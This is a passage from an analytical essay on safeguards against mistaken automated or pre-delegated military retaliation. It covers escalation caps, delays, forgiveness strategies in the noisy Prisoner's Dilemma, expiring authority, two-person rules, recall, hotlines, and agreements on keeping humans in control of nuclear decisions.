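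A cap protects a designer who has misestimated the multipliers. In the earlier example, where acts grew by 20% a round, from 10 to 383 in 20 rounds, a system that had to wait for new orders after three rounds would have stopped the exchange at about 17. An opponent who knows the cap may keep escalating past it, but will then face people who have had time to think.

A delay gives people time to discover a mistake, as the five-second pause in trading did in 2010. Delays suit punishment better than interception, as long as the weapons can survive the wait.

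Forgiveness deals with a different problem, in which an accidental quarrel continues because each side retaliates equally. Researchers have studied it mostly in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, where two players each choose in every round whether to cooperate or defect. Tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move, won the political scientist Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments around 1980. But if one of two tit-for-tat players defects by mistake, the other defects in the next round, and they take turns retaliating until another mistake interrupts them. If every move has the same chance of going wrong, however small, they cooperate only half the time in the long run.

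If each player ignores a defection with probability *g*, a mistake leads to an average of (1 − *g*)/*g* retaliations, which is nine if *g* is 10% and two if *g* is a third. But if *g* is too high, the rule no longer deters attacks. In an earlier example, any chance of retaliation above 30% deterred a hostile state, so a rule could ignore half of the state's attacks and still deter it, but not 80%.

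Wu and Axelrod (1995), in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, compared three ways of handling such mistakes:

- Generous tit-for-tat sometimes lets a defection go unpunished. It was highly effective against players who had not adapted to errors.
- Contrite tit-for-tat does not hit back when the other player is punishing its own mistake. It did even better against players who had adapted, because it restored cooperation quickly without the risk of exploitation.
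- Pavlov changes its move whenever its last payoff was low. It did not perform reliably.

Contrition would be hard to build into a standing response, because a state would have to recognise that its own forces had fired by mistake and then accept a retaliatory strike without responding.

The best strategy also depends on the other players. *A new preprint* (2025) describes a rerun of Axelrod's second tournament with every strategy the researchers could obtain. Tit-for-tat did not win, and the best of the original entries finished 16th. The researchers recommend being generous when errors are common and ready to retaliate when matches are short.

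People become more forgiving when they know that mistakes happen. In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012) had 384 people play for money in pairs. In each round, a player could pay 2 points to give the partner a larger benefit. After each round, there was a seven-in-eight chance of another. In some versions, the computer reversed a fixed share of moves at random. Players learned when their own move had been reversed, but not when their partner's had. The table gives the results when the benefit was 8 points.

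| Share of moves reversed | Moves that were cooperative | Kept cooperating after partner's first defection | Resumed cooperating after punishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 42% | 19% |
| 1 in 16 | 82% | 77% | 47% |
| 1 in 8 | 59% | 66% | 32% |

People cooperated about as much when one move in 16 went wrong as when there were no errors. Many waited for two or three defections before punishing. FORRT's replication atlas entry, *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, lists one attempt to repeat the study, which succeeded.

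Leniency worked less well when there was little to gain from cooperating. With one move in eight reversed, people cooperated 32% of the time when the benefit was 3 points and 49% to 61% of the time when it was larger.

A patient opponent can also exploit leniency. A player who punishes only after two defections in a row never punishes someone who defects every other round. With the 8-point benefit and no errors, the exploiter averages 7 points a round, instead of 6 from steady cooperation, and the victim averages 2. Fudenberg and colleagues found that this alternating strategy beat such leniency in every version with errors.

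The players in the experiment lost a few cents to each mistake and could expect several more rounds. Forgiveness therefore makes most sense for border clashes and cyberattacks, where a state can withstand an attack without retaliating. After a nuclear strike, there may be no later round in which to resume cooperation.

### Keeping a way to stop

A standing response can outlast the reasons for it. Johnson's advisers were still trying to narrow the American nuclear instructions nine years after Eisenhower approved them. An expiry date forces leaders to review such an order or let it lapse.

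Expiring authority also works when communications fail. Iran's president may have struggled in 2026 to get a ceasefire order to units acting alone. If their authority had run out every two days unless headquarters renewed it, units that had lost contact would soon have stopped, provided they followed their orders. But an enemy could exploit this by cutting communications and waiting. Short expiry periods therefore suit conventional attacks that a government may want to end quickly, but not retaliation meant to follow the government's destruction.

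Two-person rules protect against one rogue or mistaken officer. So do coded locks that need a message from the capital, but Feaver and Geers explain that such locks conflict with pre-delegation, since the commander must be able to act when no message can arrive. A two-person rule avoids this conflict because both people can be in the same bunker. However, either person can block a genuine order. If each wrongly refuses 5% of the time, independently, the response fails about 10% of the time.

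Recall is the last chance to correct a mistake after launch, but it is worth little unless operators have enough time and information to use it. Patriot's operators can abort an interceptor in flight, and an army inquiry recommended a reprimand for the officer who did not abort the one that hit the F-18. Hawley thought this unfair because the evidence was much clearer afterwards than in the few moments the officer had.

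A recall option can also weaken a threat, because an opponent may expect the owner to back down. In the Chicken example, B yields as long as he thinks the chance of a collision is above 18%. A can therefore keep a recall option and still deter B, provided B thinks A is less than 82% likely to use it. The option would weaken the threat more against an opponent who was harder to frighten.

Let *F* be the yearly chance that the response fires by mistake, *m* the share of those mistakes that a recall would stop, and *D* the damage from each. Let *i* be the increase in the yearly chance of attack because the threat is weaker, and *K* the damage from an attack. Recall is worth having if

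*m*·*F*·*D* > *i*·*K*

Suppose *F* is 1%, *m* is 90%, *D* is 1,000 and *K* is 300. Recall then saves 9 a year on average, so it is worth having unless it raises the yearly chance of attack by more than three percentage points. Nuclear retaliation has a very large *D*, which favours recall. But an enemy who learned the recall code for the missiles could stop the retaliation himself, and *i* would then be large.

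Hotlines let leaders explain an accident before the other side responds. Washington and Moscow set one up in 1963, after messages had taken hours to arrive during the Cuban crisis. A hotline barely weakens deterrence, but it can't stop two machines that respond in seconds, and a leader may not believe what he hears. Warnings can also fail to reach the people who need them. In January 1995 Russian radar operators took a Norwegian research rocket for a possible American missile. Norway had announced the launch weeks earlier, but the notice had not reached them.

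### Agreeing limits with the other side

One state's safeguards can't prevent joint execution if its opponent has none. On 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in Lima that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement did little to weaken deterrence, because both countries have weapons that could survive a first strike.

The agreement was a political statement with no inspections or penalties, and Biden left office two months later. In 2026, Schwartz and Horowitz still counted both countries among those with some commitment to human control. But Russia had made none, and North Korea's 2022 law is at odds with such a commitment.

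Even a binding version would need a definition of control. American air-defence systems have long had to operate under "positive human control", and Hawley indicates that this requirement already applied in 2003. He says that nobody has clearly defined it, and that officials consider it met by little more than "a warm body at the system's control station". By that standard, humans were in control when Patriot shot down the Tornado and the F-18. A stricter definition might require that the operator have independent evidence and enough time to examine it, and that the system fire only on a separate command from the operator.

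Verification is another obstacle. Inspectors under New START, the American-Russian nuclear treaty that expired in February 2026, could count the warheads on a missile, but they could not have confirmed that a launch program kept humans involved in the decision.

Governments can more easily verify limits on visible behaviour. In 1972 the American and Soviet navies agreed not to simulate attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at each other's ships, and each captain could see whether the other was complying. Such an agreement removes some of the signals that might set off a standing response, so it can help even if neither side reveals its orders. But each navy has to give up a way of intimidating the other.
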